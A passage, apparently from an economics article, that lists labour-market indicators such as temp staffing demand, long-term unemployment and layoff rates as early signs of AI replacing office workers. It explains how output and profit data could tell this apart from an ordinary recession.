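| Demand for temporary staff | Adecco's revenue up 3.7% | A fall in office temps while clients' sales grow |
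| Experienced staff in AI-exposed occupations | Up about 10% since late 2022 (ages 35 to 49) | A sustained fall |
| Americans unemployed for 15 weeks or more | Unchanged over the year | A steady rise, mostly among office workers |
| US layoff rate | About 1% a month | Well above 1% for several months |

Temporary staff come early in the list because employers can let them go without redundancy pay. Adecco could make its scenarios far more useful by publishing monthly figures for office temp orders, separate from warehouse and factory orders.

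Several of these signs would also appear in an ordinary recession, but economists could look at output to tell whether AI was the cause. In a recession, companies dismiss people because they are selling less, and builders and factory workers are usually among the first to lose their jobs. If AI were replacing people, companies would keep producing as much as before, or more, while office workers' total hours fell and profits grew as a share of income.
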